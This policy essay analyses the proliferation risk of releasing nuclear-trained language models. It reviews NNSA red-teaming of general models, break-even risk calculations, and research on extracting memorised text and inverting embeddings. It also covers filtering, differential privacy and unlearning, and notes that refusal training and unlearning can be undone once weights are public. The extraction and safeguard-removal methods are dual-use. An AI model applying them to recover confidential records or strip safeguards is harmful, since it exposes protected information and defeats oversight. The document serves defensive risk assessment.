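The main argument that a nuclear model would add little risk is that fissile material is hard to get. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, held workshops with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to high-quality material, not dangerous knowledge. It also notes that nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself is hard to identify, more so than in biology and chemistry.

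The workshops covered theft and sabotage at civil nuclear sites. The Frontier Model Forum left out weapon design because it is hard to study without secret information. Its conclusion therefore applies better to groups that would have to steal nuclear material than to a state that can produce its own. The forum also suggests that testing the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models, which may be correct but is also convenient for AI companies.

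Material and knowledge are also harder to separate than this argument implies. Nuclear sites protect their material partly by keeping security arrangements secret, so a model trained on plant records could help someone obtain that material.

States face the different obstacle of building an industry. Producing fissile material has usually required large facilities that inspectors and satellites have a good chance of finding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) attribute much of the success in preventing secret programmes to how difficult and visible this production is. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although the basic physics has been public for decades.

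Hands-on skill is another barrier. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed US weapon designers and argued in 1995 that much of their skill was tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice and colleagues but cannot fully write down. A language model learns from text, so it would miss anything that nobody recorded.

Libya's experience supports the view that information alone is not enough to build a weapon. It bought equipment and weapon-design documents from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, but had made little progress when it gave up its programme in 2003. Libya told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to evaluate the documents. However, language models are particularly good at explaining difficult documents to people without the right training.

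### Two attempts to design a weapon from public sources

The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known evidence on the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran it from 1964 to 1967 to find out whether a country with no weapons experience could design one from public sources. The laboratory gave the task to young physicists who had doctorates but had never worked on weapons or had access to weapon secrets. They produced a paper design that the laboratory judged credible.

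In the 1960s a few physicists designed a nuclear weapon from public information, which suggests that a model trained on public nuclear text would add little to what a state's scientists could already work out. But when the physicists described an experiment they wanted to run, weapon experts at the laboratory told them what the result would have been, and a real programme would lack that help. The physicists also did not have to obtain material or build anything.

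The experiment could also be read as a warning about AI, because a model might do in weeks what took the physicists nearly three years. How much this matters depends on how long the rest of the programme takes. If a state needs eight years to produce material and three to complete a design, it can do both at once, and finishing the design in a month would not get it the weapon any sooner. A model that shortened the work on material would.

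In the 1970s a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, wrote a paper on the design of a crude atomic bomb. Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* describes how Phillips used textbooks, declassified reports and enquiries to companies. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the project but made it a condition that he would not supply secret information himself. Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. He was most alarmed by how quickly and easily a 20-year-old had collected the information.

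The student paper is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment. Nobody built or tested its design, and a high grade does not show that it would have worked. Both cases are also famous because they impressed people, and other attempts may have failed without anyone recording them.

Fast Company argues that language models can now do what Phillips did, faster and on a larger scale. This is a reasonable concern about general-purpose models, but a weaker argument against releasing a model like AtomicGPT, because general-purpose models already combine information across fields and the released nuclear models are less capable.

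### How a state might benefit

Help with planning, solving technical problems and buying equipment is more useful to a state than to someone working alone. A state may already have reactors, factories and engineers, so better advice could save it months or prevent an expensive mistake. Someone working alone would still have no fissile material, even with the same advice.

Allison and Herzog make the most detailed case that AI could help a state build a nuclear weapon. They argue that companies train general-purpose models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for these skills, and the same skills are useful for weapons work. Models may guide less experienced staff through work that used to require scarce experts, so a state that had ruled out a weapon as too difficult might reconsider.

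States often struggle to absorb new technology, so a released model might not help them build a weapon. Allison and Herzog discuss work by Montgomery, who points out that complexity, dependence on tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed past nuclear programmes. They reply that AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it. This is probably true, but knowing how to use a chatbot does not give an engineer practical workshop skills, and Allison and Herzog offer no test showing that a model can teach those skills.

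Evidence from biology suggests that AI can partly replace expertise, at least in written plans. For its system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked teams of biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams included experts on plant diseases and three had only general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts.

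In separate tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others tended to carry the errors into their own work. A state's scientists would be better able to catch errors than a lone amateur. These results come from small exercises in another field, and the teams did not have to carry out their plans.

Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of the contest between technologies that help secret weapon programmes and technologies that detect them. They put each side on an abstract scale, with detection starting at 50 and proliferation at 20. The larger detection's lead, the more likely the world is to discover a secret programme. The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is:

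R = ∫ λ(t) × [1 − d(t)] dt, from t = 0 to 10

Here λ is the yearly rate of secret attempts and d is the chance of detecting one. Allison and Herzog set λ at 0.05 by assuming that each of ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in a given year. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

In the mildest scenario, the technologies that help proliferators at first double about every three years, and they overtake detection after about 6.3 years. R is then 0.17, which gives a 16% chance of an undetected attempt within the decade. The table gives the results for all three scenarios as percentages. The fourth column assumes that more states try once the odds favour them, and the last assumes large early investments in detection and no such increase in attempts.

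| Scenario | Initial doubling time | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years | If better odds tempt more states | With much better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% |

Allison and Herzog present these as illustrations, not predictions. The starting values and growth rates are assumptions, and a single scale combines AI with 3D printing and other manufacturing technology. Allison and Herzog also cap how far proliferators can advance, because even perfect design advice would not remove the limits on material.

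In the fastest scenario, better detection barely helps unless better odds of success would also tempt more states to try to build a weapon. Allison and Herzog therefore suggest other measures, including controls on model weights. They are mainly concerned with powerful general-purpose models. Applying their argument to a nuclear model would require showing that it gives a state something the general-purpose models do not.

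Other specialists share the concern. In a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) say that commercial innovation is increasing risks that include nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, warn that AI may eventually help states overcome obstacles to building a bomb. These warnings are not independent, since Shaw also co-wrote the 2026 article and Herzog co-wrote the research it cites.

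### What governments and companies have tested

The US government has tested general-purpose models for nuclear risks, but the public knows almost nothing about the results. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it fail or misbehave) since April. The NNSA then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic, which believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, did not disclose the findings.

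Even Anthropic sees little of the evidence. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, it relies on the NNSA to test its models for nuclear risks and does no such testing itself. To protect secret information, the NNSA gives Anthropic only general guidance and high-level metrics. Anthropic does not publish the results. Its work with the NNSA did lead to the query classifier it uses on Claude, but a cautious company might build one even if the testers had found no serious danger.

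In 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. In January 2025, OpenAI concluded in its system card for a later model, o3-mini, that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop radiological or nuclear weapons. The company added that it had used only unclassified information, which limited what the tests could show.

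Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Fission for Algorithms*, has criticised the NNSA tests for a different reason. In a 2025 *WIRED* article, she argued that if Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear data, a reassuring result would prove little, because it might reflect the missing data rather than thorough testing. She also doubted that such tests were a sound basis for a classifier. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work aims to prepare for future risks, and that working with the NNSA lets it assess those risks and build safeguards.

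Anthropic's reply is a good reason to keep testing, but it does not address Khlaaf's main point. Someone deciding whether to release Claude has little need to know why the model failed, provided the testers tried hard enough. KAERI does need to know, because a model trained on internal reports might succeed where Claude failed. Claude's failure is therefore very little evidence that KAERI-GPT would fail too.

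### How companies rank nuclear risk

Leading AI companies now give nuclear weapons less prominence in their safety frameworks than biological ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts nuclear and radiological risks among its "Research Categories", which are areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. Those criteria include being measurable and being "net new", which is close to the idea of marginal risk. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, still includes nuclear risks in one of its main categories.

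Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 used a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The summary of findings in the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but none specifically for nuclear weapons. Instead, Anthropic mentions weapons development in general under the risks of automated research. The May 2026 update to Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), also revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

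A company's low ranking of nuclear weapons risk is weak evidence that the risk is low. The company may rank it low because nuclear material is hard to get, or because secrecy prevents the company from measuring the risk. An institute should not treat the ranking as approval to publish a nuclear model.

Congress may make government testing more regular. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reports a bipartisan proposal for a nuclear evaluation programme. This is probably the ATOMIC Act, which KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) describes in more detail. Before public release, Energy Department laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks, including whether they generate Restricted Data.

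The ATOMIC Act would apply only to the largest developers, such as those that had spent $2 billion on AI in the previous five years. It defines advanced AI by a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, as the withdrawn export rule did, and AtomicGPT falls far below that. The bill would therefore leave out most institutes that train nuclear models, even if their training text was more sensitive than a large company's.

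### The missing comparison

No published test has measured how much more a nuclear-trained model helps with weapons work than a general-purpose one. The government has tested general-purpose models, while developers of nuclear-trained models have tested their own on questions about reactor engineering. Scores on these questions do not show whether a model is dangerous or safe.

A better test would give three groups of engineers the same tasks. The first group would have documents and a search engine, the second would also have the best open-weight general model, and the third would have all of these plus the nuclear model. The difference in performance between the second and third groups would show the nuclear model's contribution. If the tasks involved weapons, a government laboratory would have to run the test in secret, but it could tell the developer whether the difference was large.

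Testers could give the general model the same public documents through retrieval, to find out whether the advantage came from the training or from having the text. They could also compare versions trained with and without the internal reports, as Yeom and Yu plan to do for ordinary nuclear questions. If only the version trained with the reports did better, the institute could publish the version trained without them.

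Even a good trial would measure success on particular tasks, not the chance that someone builds a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in biology, where it is unsure how its test results translate into real-world help.

### A break-even calculation

Without measurements, a developer can at least calculate how small the risk would have to be for a release to be worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model brings benefits of $10 million a year, and the harm to avoid is a nuclear attack costing $1 trillion. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The benefits outweigh the expected harm only if the release adds less than this to the yearly chance of an attack:

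$10 million / $1 trillion = 10^7 / 10^12 = 1 in 100,000

The limit rises in proportion to the benefit and falls in proportion to the harm.

| Case | Yearly benefit | Harm | Largest acceptable increase in yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 million | $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Larger benefit | $100 million | $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A hosted service could provide 90% of the benefit | $1 million | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
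| Smaller harm | $10 million | $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Larger harm | $10 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Developers should count only the benefits and risks that publishing the weights adds. If most users would be equally happy with a monitored hosted service, the added benefit is small, and it has to outweigh the added risk to justify open release.

Time also matters because nobody can recall the weights. Suppose the model is useful for three years, until something better replaces it, but the information in it could help a weapon programme for ten. Ignoring discounting, the limit becomes:

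(3 × $10 million) / (10 × $1 trillion) = 3 in 1,000,000

That is about 1 in 333,000 a year. This adjustment mainly affects models trained on unpublished text. For a model trained on public text, the risk and the benefit should shrink together as general-purpose models improve.

A release could also make an attack less likely. If independent researchers used the model to find undeclared nuclear work, and this reduced the yearly chance of an attack by 0.5 in 100,000, the developer could accept that much more risk from misuse, raising the limit in the original example to 1.5 in 100,000. As with the other benefits, this counts only if the researchers could not have used the model under controlled access.

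The limit becomes easier to picture when one divides it by the number of attempts. Using Allison and Herzog's assumed rate of 0.05 secret state programmes a year, the limit for each attempt is:

(1 / 100,000) / 0.05 = 1 in 5,000

To stay below the limit, a release that does not change how many states try to build a weapon must raise the chance that an attempt leads to an attack by less than 1 in 5,000. No realistic trial could detect such a small effect. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need about 36 million people in each group to detect a difference that small if 10% of people succeeded at the task without the nuclear model. Testing can therefore identify a model that helps a lot, but it cannot confirm that the added risk is below the limit.

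Developers therefore have to rely on arguments about whether similar help is available elsewhere. The added risk from AtomicGPT is plausibly far below 1 in 100,000, because a weapon programme could use better general-purpose models and the same public text. Nobody outside the institute can make that argument for KAERI-GPT without knowing what the reports contain.

Supporters of open release can object that such a strict limit would also rule out many physics textbooks, since a textbook could conceivably help a weapon programme and its publisher could not prove that the added chance was below 1 in 100,000. This is a fair warning against withholding material whenever its risk is unmeasured. But a new textbook usually repeats what is in older ones, so its publisher can argue, as the developer of AtomicGPT can, that the same information is available elsewhere. The developer of a model trained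 on unpublished reports cannot make that argument.

Others reject the idea of a break-even point. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction, and the organisers later adopted a set of principles, which Herzog and colleagues reproduce. Under the first, AI systems must never erode the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons. Read literally, this would rule out any release that added to the risk, whatever its benefits. Developers would not have to put a value on the harm from a nuclear attack, but they would still have to judge whether a particular model added any risk.

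## Whether sensitive text can be kept out of, or recovered from, the weights

The risk of releasing a model like KAERI-GPT depends on how much of its training text remains in the weights. A model has memorised a passage if it has stored it and can reproduce it, and extraction means recovering such passages from the model's output. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that language models memorise some, but not all, of their training text. An institute therefore needs to know how much text its model has memorised and from which documents.

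### Why models memorise some passages

During training, a model can predict the next word of most sentences from general knowledge of the language and the subject. It cannot predict a serial number or an unusual test result this way, so it can improve on such passages only by memorising them. Training a model to predict accurately therefore leads to some memorisation. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) cites theoretical work showing that a model may have to memorise some examples to get close to the best possible performance.

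Repetition matters because small gains in confidence add up over a passage. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 and picks its words according to these probabilities. The chance that it reproduces the whole passage is:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

If further repetitions raise the probability to 0.99, the chance becomes:

0.99^50 ≈ 61%

The best controlled evidence comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text up to 256 times. When a biography had appeared 16 times, a model with eight billion weights could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if given only the person's name. Larger models needed fewer repetitions. Models trained on five times as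 much other text memorised the same insertions more slowly, because the extra text diluted them.

Memorisation also depended heavily on when the passages appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them, but when they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. This is a concern for nuclear models because continued pre-training puts the specialist text at the end.

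A developer that discovers a sensitive report in its training corpus cannot count on further training on clean text to erase it from the model. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares a base model with a version given continued pre-training on a mixture that was one-third original text. The share of outputs that copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from the original text fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%.

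### How much specialist models copy

The closest published measurements to the nuclear case come from medicine, where developers also continue pre-training general-purpose models on technical documents. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, prompted several of these models with the first 50 tokens of a training text and had them generate 500 more. They counted a text as memorised if the continuation matched at least 50 consecutive tokens of the original.

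| Model | Training text | Base model | After continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | Clinical guidelines | 0.55% | 8.85% |
| Med-Llama-3-8B | Clinical guidelines | 2.22% | 8.80% |
| Me-LLaMA-13B | Hospital notes | 0.02% (smaller base) | 5.41% |
| Meditron-7B | Abstracts | 0.29% | 0.33% |
| Meditron-7B | Full research papers | 0.05% | 0.11% |

The same model copied from guidelines at about 80 times the rate it copied from research papers. Li and colleagues attribute the high rates in medicine to how uniform the text is. There were also far fewer guidelines, 46,000 against 4.9 million papers. An archive of nuclear reports probably resembles the guidelines more than the papers, since it is small and many of its documents follow a standard form. The larger Meditron-70B copied from 14.35% of the guidelines, so a bigger base model would raise the risk.

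Much of what the models copied was useless. Li and colleagues read 400 of the copied guideline passages, and 192 were the same kind of website disclaimer. A model trained on nuclear text might similarly reproduce hundreds of cover sheets and distribution notices before reproducing a measurement.

Later training on medical exam questions left most of the copying in place. Of the guideline texts that Meditron-7B copied from either before or after this training, it copied from 72% both times when given 50-token prompts, and from 87% when given 500-token prompts. The instruction tuning that turns a nuclear model into a chatbot is therefore unlikely to remove what it memorised earlier.

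Copying can be even more common when the corpus is very small and the model is trained on it several times. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, trained models on up to 5,000 samples for up to eight passes. On average, the models could complete 12.2% to 25.7% of the samples word for word, and the largest model had the highest rate. This test required only 20 matching tokens, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the table. Copying rose sharply in the first few passes, often before the models reached their best performance.

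Two other experiments show how much the results depend on the text. In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights exactly reproduced the next 16 tokens for 42.4% of prompts after training on specialist biology data, but the prompts all came from one enzyme-labelling task. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses invented documents, which no model could have seen before. Models trained repeatedly on these documents memorised their endings word for word, but almost never reproduced the endings of similar documents held back from training.

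That comparison with unseen text matters because a model can sometimes guess a predictable sentence without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends calibrating a test on text outside the training data before treating a match as memorisation. KAERI has the original reports, so it could do this for KAERI-GPT by comparing the model's continuations of those reports with its continuations of reports left out of training.

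Recovering text would be harder for an outsider than for the institute. Most of these tests start with part of the original passage, which an outsider may not have. Text can still be recovered without it, as *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed for GPT-2, an early generative model. The researchers generated more than half a million samples and picked out 1,800 likely cases, over 600 of which were copied from the training text, according to *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). They confirmed matches by searching the web. Someone doing the same with a model trained on internal reports would have no public copy to check against and might not be able to tell real text from invented text.

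### A worked example

Suppose an institute trains a model on 4,000 reports of 20,000 words each, or 80 million words. If someone could recover 0.1% of that text word for word, they would have 80,000 words, or 160 pages at 500 words a page.

The 0.1% is only an assumption, and the medical rates cannot simply replace it, because they count texts rather than words. One way to use them is to treat each of the corpus's 160,000 pages as a separate text. A match of 50 tokens is about 37.5 words, so the rate for research papers gives:

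160,000 × 0.11% × 37.5 ≈ 6,600 words

| Rate | Pages that yield a passage | Minimum words recovered | Equivalent in full pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, 0.11% | 176 | 6,600 | 13 |
| Hospital notes, 5.41% | About 8,700 | 325,000 | 650 |
| Clinical guidelines, 8.85% | About 14,200 | 531,000 | 1,060 |

These figures assume that someone already has the first 50 tokens of every page, so an outsider would probably recover much less. But matches can be longer than 50 tokens, and Li and colleagues found up to twice as many cases when they also counted close paraphrases.

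The risk depends more on which pages a user can recover than on how many. Half a page on a weakness in a plant's security might do more harm than a thousand pages of disclaimers. An average recovery rate doesn't show whether a user can recover that half page, so the institute has to identify its most sensitive passages and test them separately.

A model can also reveal a fact without copying the sentence that contained it. Wei and colleagues found that, at high levels of repetition, their larger model was better at recalling personal details from a name alone when it had been trained on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. A low rate of exact copying is therefore much less reassuring about secrets than about copyright.

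### Encoders and search indexes

Text is harder to extract from encoder models such as NukeLM and FERMI than from generative ones. Researchers who tried to recover patients' conditions from ClinicalBERT, an encoder trained on hospital notes, had little success. Of the sentences they got it to produce that contained a patient's name, only 4% also contained one of that patient's real conditions. Always guessing the most common name or condition worked better than their other attacks. *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models* (2022) cautions that it is unclear whether the method was too weak or the model had memorized little.

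Encoders can still retain facts, as BERT did with the invented locations in the AJAX study. That test shows what someone can extract from an encoder if they already know which question to ask. The risk is smaller than with a chatbot, but a developer should not assume that an encoder's weights contain no sensitive information.

A search index needs more care than the encoder that produced it. The encoder converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the index stores these embeddings. Some organisations treat an index as safe to keep or share because it contains no readable text.

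In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this assumption by training a second model to turn embeddings back into text. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the share they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
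| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open weights) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Health questions often repeat the same phrasing, which may explain their higher rates. The recovered texts were only about a dozen words long. An index of nuclear reports would usually store passages of several hundred words, which should be harder to reconstruct exactly, but an approximate reconstruction could still reveal what a confidential report is about. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that earlier work recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly under more favourable conditions.

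Encoders like FERMI represent each passage as a weighted list of words from their vocabulary, so anyone with the index that stores these lists can read many of the passage's important terms directly. Atomic Canyon could safely publish weights trained on public files, but a plant that used them to index its own records should protect the index as carefully as the records.

### Removing documents before training

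The surest remedy is to leave sensitive text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of how well this works in *Deep Ignorance*. They tried to produce open-weight models with little knowledge of dangerous biology, and measured that knowledge with less hazardous questions on related topics.

The full version of their filter had two stages. Software first searched for words on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 specialist documents. Over 90% of the training documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then scored the rest and rejected those with scores that were too high. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version rejected every document the blocklist caught, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of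 training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted learning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. Methods applied after training had failed after at most a tenth as much further training.

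Later work has supported filtering but questioned how long its effect lasts:

- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks on viral proteins and did not harm their performance on others. The effect was greater in larger models.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained the model against that knowledge throughout pre-training. Relearning it then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.
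- Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance seen in *Deep Ignorance* may be an artefact of how the models store their weights, and that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning.

The disagreement is about how quickly someone could teach a filtered model a subject, which requires suitable text. They can find that text for public subjects, but they would have to obtain an institute's unpublished reports before they could retrain the model on them. Filtering should therefore protect unpublished nuclear reports better than it protects general knowledge of a dangerous field, even if Rosati and colleagues are right.

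Nuclear developers also have less control over training data than O'Brien and colleagues did, because they usually start from somebody else's base model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training. KAERI can choose which reports to add but cannot remove what the base model's developer included.

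### The limits of filtering nuclear text

Whoever decides what the filter should catch on classified subjects needs a security clearance and access to the US Department of Energy's classification guides. The blocklist would also be sensitive, since it would reveal which terms and topics officials consider important. O'Brien and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem because they built their blocklist from documents that researchers must register to download.

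A national laboratory could run a secret filter on its own computers, but outsiders could not check it, and a university without cleared staff could not build one. The classifier that Anthropic developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration suggests a compromise in which officials give developers a less detailed list that uncleared people may see. A filter based on that list would catch only the obvious cases.

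A broad filter can be built without secret guidance, but it removes useful text. An institute could drop every document on enrichment and reprocessing. This would do little harm to a model for reactor maintenance, but it would defeat the purpose of NukeLM, which has to recognise papers about the fuel cycle.

Reviewers will also miss some sensitive pages. At the rate in the 2007 batch of declassified US records, about one page in 3,400, the 160,000 pages in the worked example would include about 47. The expected number from which someone could recover a passage, given the opening words, would be:

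47 × 0.11% ≈ 0.05 at the rate for research papers

47 × 8.85% ≈ 4 at the rate for guidelines

These figures are rough, but they show that the outcome depends as much on the copying rate as on the reviewers. An institute that reviews its documents and reduces copying gets both benefits.

Deleting one document may not remove its contents if others quote it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes earlier research in which models completed passages they had never seen in exactly that form. One likely reason is that near-copies remained in the training text. Nuclear archives contain many revisions of the same safety analysis, so a reviewer who removes one version should look for the others.

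Filtering also cannot stop a model from combining harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion, a problem known in classification law as compilation or association. It doesn't stop a model from using a document that a user supplies, either. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. This matters less for unpublished nuclear reports, because a user who supplies one already has it. However, the model could still explain the report to someone who lacks the training to understand it.

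### Reducing what the model keeps

Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest way to reduce copying. It reduces accuracy only slightly, and many developers already do it for other reasons. It is less effective against repeated facts than repeated sentences. Translating confidential reports into a second language, as Yeom and Yu did with AtomicGPT's public text, would give the model another version of every fact. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that rewording can make facts easier to recall.

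Each pass through the corpus also repeats every document. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* describes a small model that Ontario Power Generation's staff trained for 20 passes on a single open textbook, *Essential CANDU*. That exposes no secrets, since the book is public and the training data included nothing export-controlled. A plant that did the same with confidential records would encourage the model to memorise them. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that a model with three billion weights needed several repetitions before it memorised text, with smaller increases after that, so a limit on the number of passes should help most if it is low.

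Slack and Al Moubayed tested two ways to limit copying during training. The first stops training once the model starts to reproduce short phrases from its training text. The second adds a penalty when the model assigns too high a probability to such phrases.

| Model | No remedy | Stopping early | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

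The penalty reduced performance on the models' tasks by about 5%, and early stopping reduced it by 7% to 8%. Neither method brought copying close to zero, so both are better suited to an internal model than to one an institute plans to release.

**Differential privacy** is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The training software limits how much any one document can change the weights and then adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee for any possible outcome of training is:

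P(outcome with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

A small value of ε means the trained model would have been almost as likely without the document, so it can reveal little about that document in particular. At ε = 1, including the document can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. But the guarantee weakens when several documents contain the same secret. For *k* documents the maximum factor is e^(*k*ε), so for five reports at ε = 1 it is e^5, or about 148.

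That is a serious weakness for an archive in which many reports discuss the same facility. The noise also lowers accuracy, especially when the corpus is small, and the method takes a lot of computing. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that neither differential privacy nor removing private details from the text is adequate for language models. In 200 outputs from a model trained on patient records, Li and colleagues found 30 identifying details that an automatic removal tool had missed and 98 other sensitive items that it was not designed to find.

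**Unlearning** tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, usually by training it to do badly on the unwanted subject. A developer could use it after finding a mistake, without paying to train the model again. Its effects don't last once the weights are public. Glarou and Jaggi note that further training can rapidly undo it, and O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary training on unrelated encyclopedia text was enough to weaken the methods they tested. The same methods helped stop a model from using dangerous passages in a prompt, so they could be worthwhile on a hosted service, where users cannot change the weights.

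**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can undo it.

### Synthetic questions and answers

An institute that cannot release its corpus could publish questions and answers based on it instead. The Canadian thesis *Training and Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes this for the nuclear industry. Its method groups passages by subject and uses a language model to write questions and answers from them. The thesis calls the approach "privacy-preserving" and says it creates training data without exposing sensitive information.

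The thesis evaluates how varied and good the questions are and how closely they match the source text, but none of these criteria shows whether the set leaks anything. A question that matches a confidential report more closely is likely to disclose more of it. The evaluation used a textbook, so any leak would have been harmless.

A synthetic training set made from confidential sources can easily leak their contents. An accurate answer about a restricted report contains a fact from that report, which anyone reading the set can see without extracting anything from a model. A model trained on the set may then learn the fact well, as Wei and colleagues' models did with reworded biographies. However, their models trained on reworded exam questions could not answer the original versions.

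Synthetic sets are more useful for avoiding copyright problems, because they can convey facts without the original wording. They are also easier to review than the weights or the full archive. An expert can read a few thousand short answers and delete any that cause concern, although choosing which to delete still requires the same clearance and judgement as filtering the reports.

An institute could test the method by planting invented facts in some source documents and marking them confidential. If it told the language model to leave out confidential details and the invented facts still appeared in the answers, real confidential details probably would too. The institute could then train a small model on the set and ask it about the invented facts, to find out whether it recalls any that the reviewers missed.
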